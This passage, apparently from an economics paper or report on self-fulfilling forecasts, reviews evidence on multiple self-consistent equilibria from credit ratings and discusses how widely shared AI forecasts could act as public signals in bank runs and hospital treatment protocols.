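This result comes closest to an estimated reaction function with more than one self-consistent value, but it is far from conclusive, because the threshold depends on the shape of curves fitted to a sample in which most governments had good ratings. *Rating Agencies* (Url, 2012) looked at four countries on the edge of the euro area from 1994 to 2011 and found no evidence of a vicious circle between interest rates and downgrades. Both results can be right if those countries' ratings fell for other reasons, but together they do not prove that there is more than one self-consistent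 value.

### Forecasts from AI systems

None of these studies measured a reaction function for an AI forecast that people act on. Researchers have to use polls, ratings and medical scores to infer how strong the reactions might be, and reactions to an AI system's forecasts could differ from all of these cases.

If millions of depositors consult the same system, they all share its errors. In Angeletos and Werning's terms, its answers then resemble one public estimate more than many private ones, particularly if people know that everyone else is asking the same system. That would make it more likely that several outcomes are self-consistent. If depositors instead consult many systems with independent errors, each answer works more like private information, which favours a single outcome. Trust also matters, because the slope can hardly exceed 1 if most readers ignore the announcement.

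Measuring the slope directly would require deliberately varying the forecast people read. In the stylised bank-run example, raising the announcement from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability of a run by 24.5 percentage points. If the average slope were exactly 1, the increase would be 20 points. Distinguishing between these two increases at 2.8 standard errors would take about 1,800 comparable banks for each announcement. No regulator would permit that experiment, and there aren't enough comparable banks.

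Hospitals are better placed to find out whether a forecast has two self-consistent values, because a treatment protocol often states its cut-off in writing. If clinical trials have established survival rates with and without the treatment, a hospital can check whether the cut-off lies between them. It also needs to know how many doctors follow the protocol, which its records can show. It can make both checks before it gives any patient a forecast.
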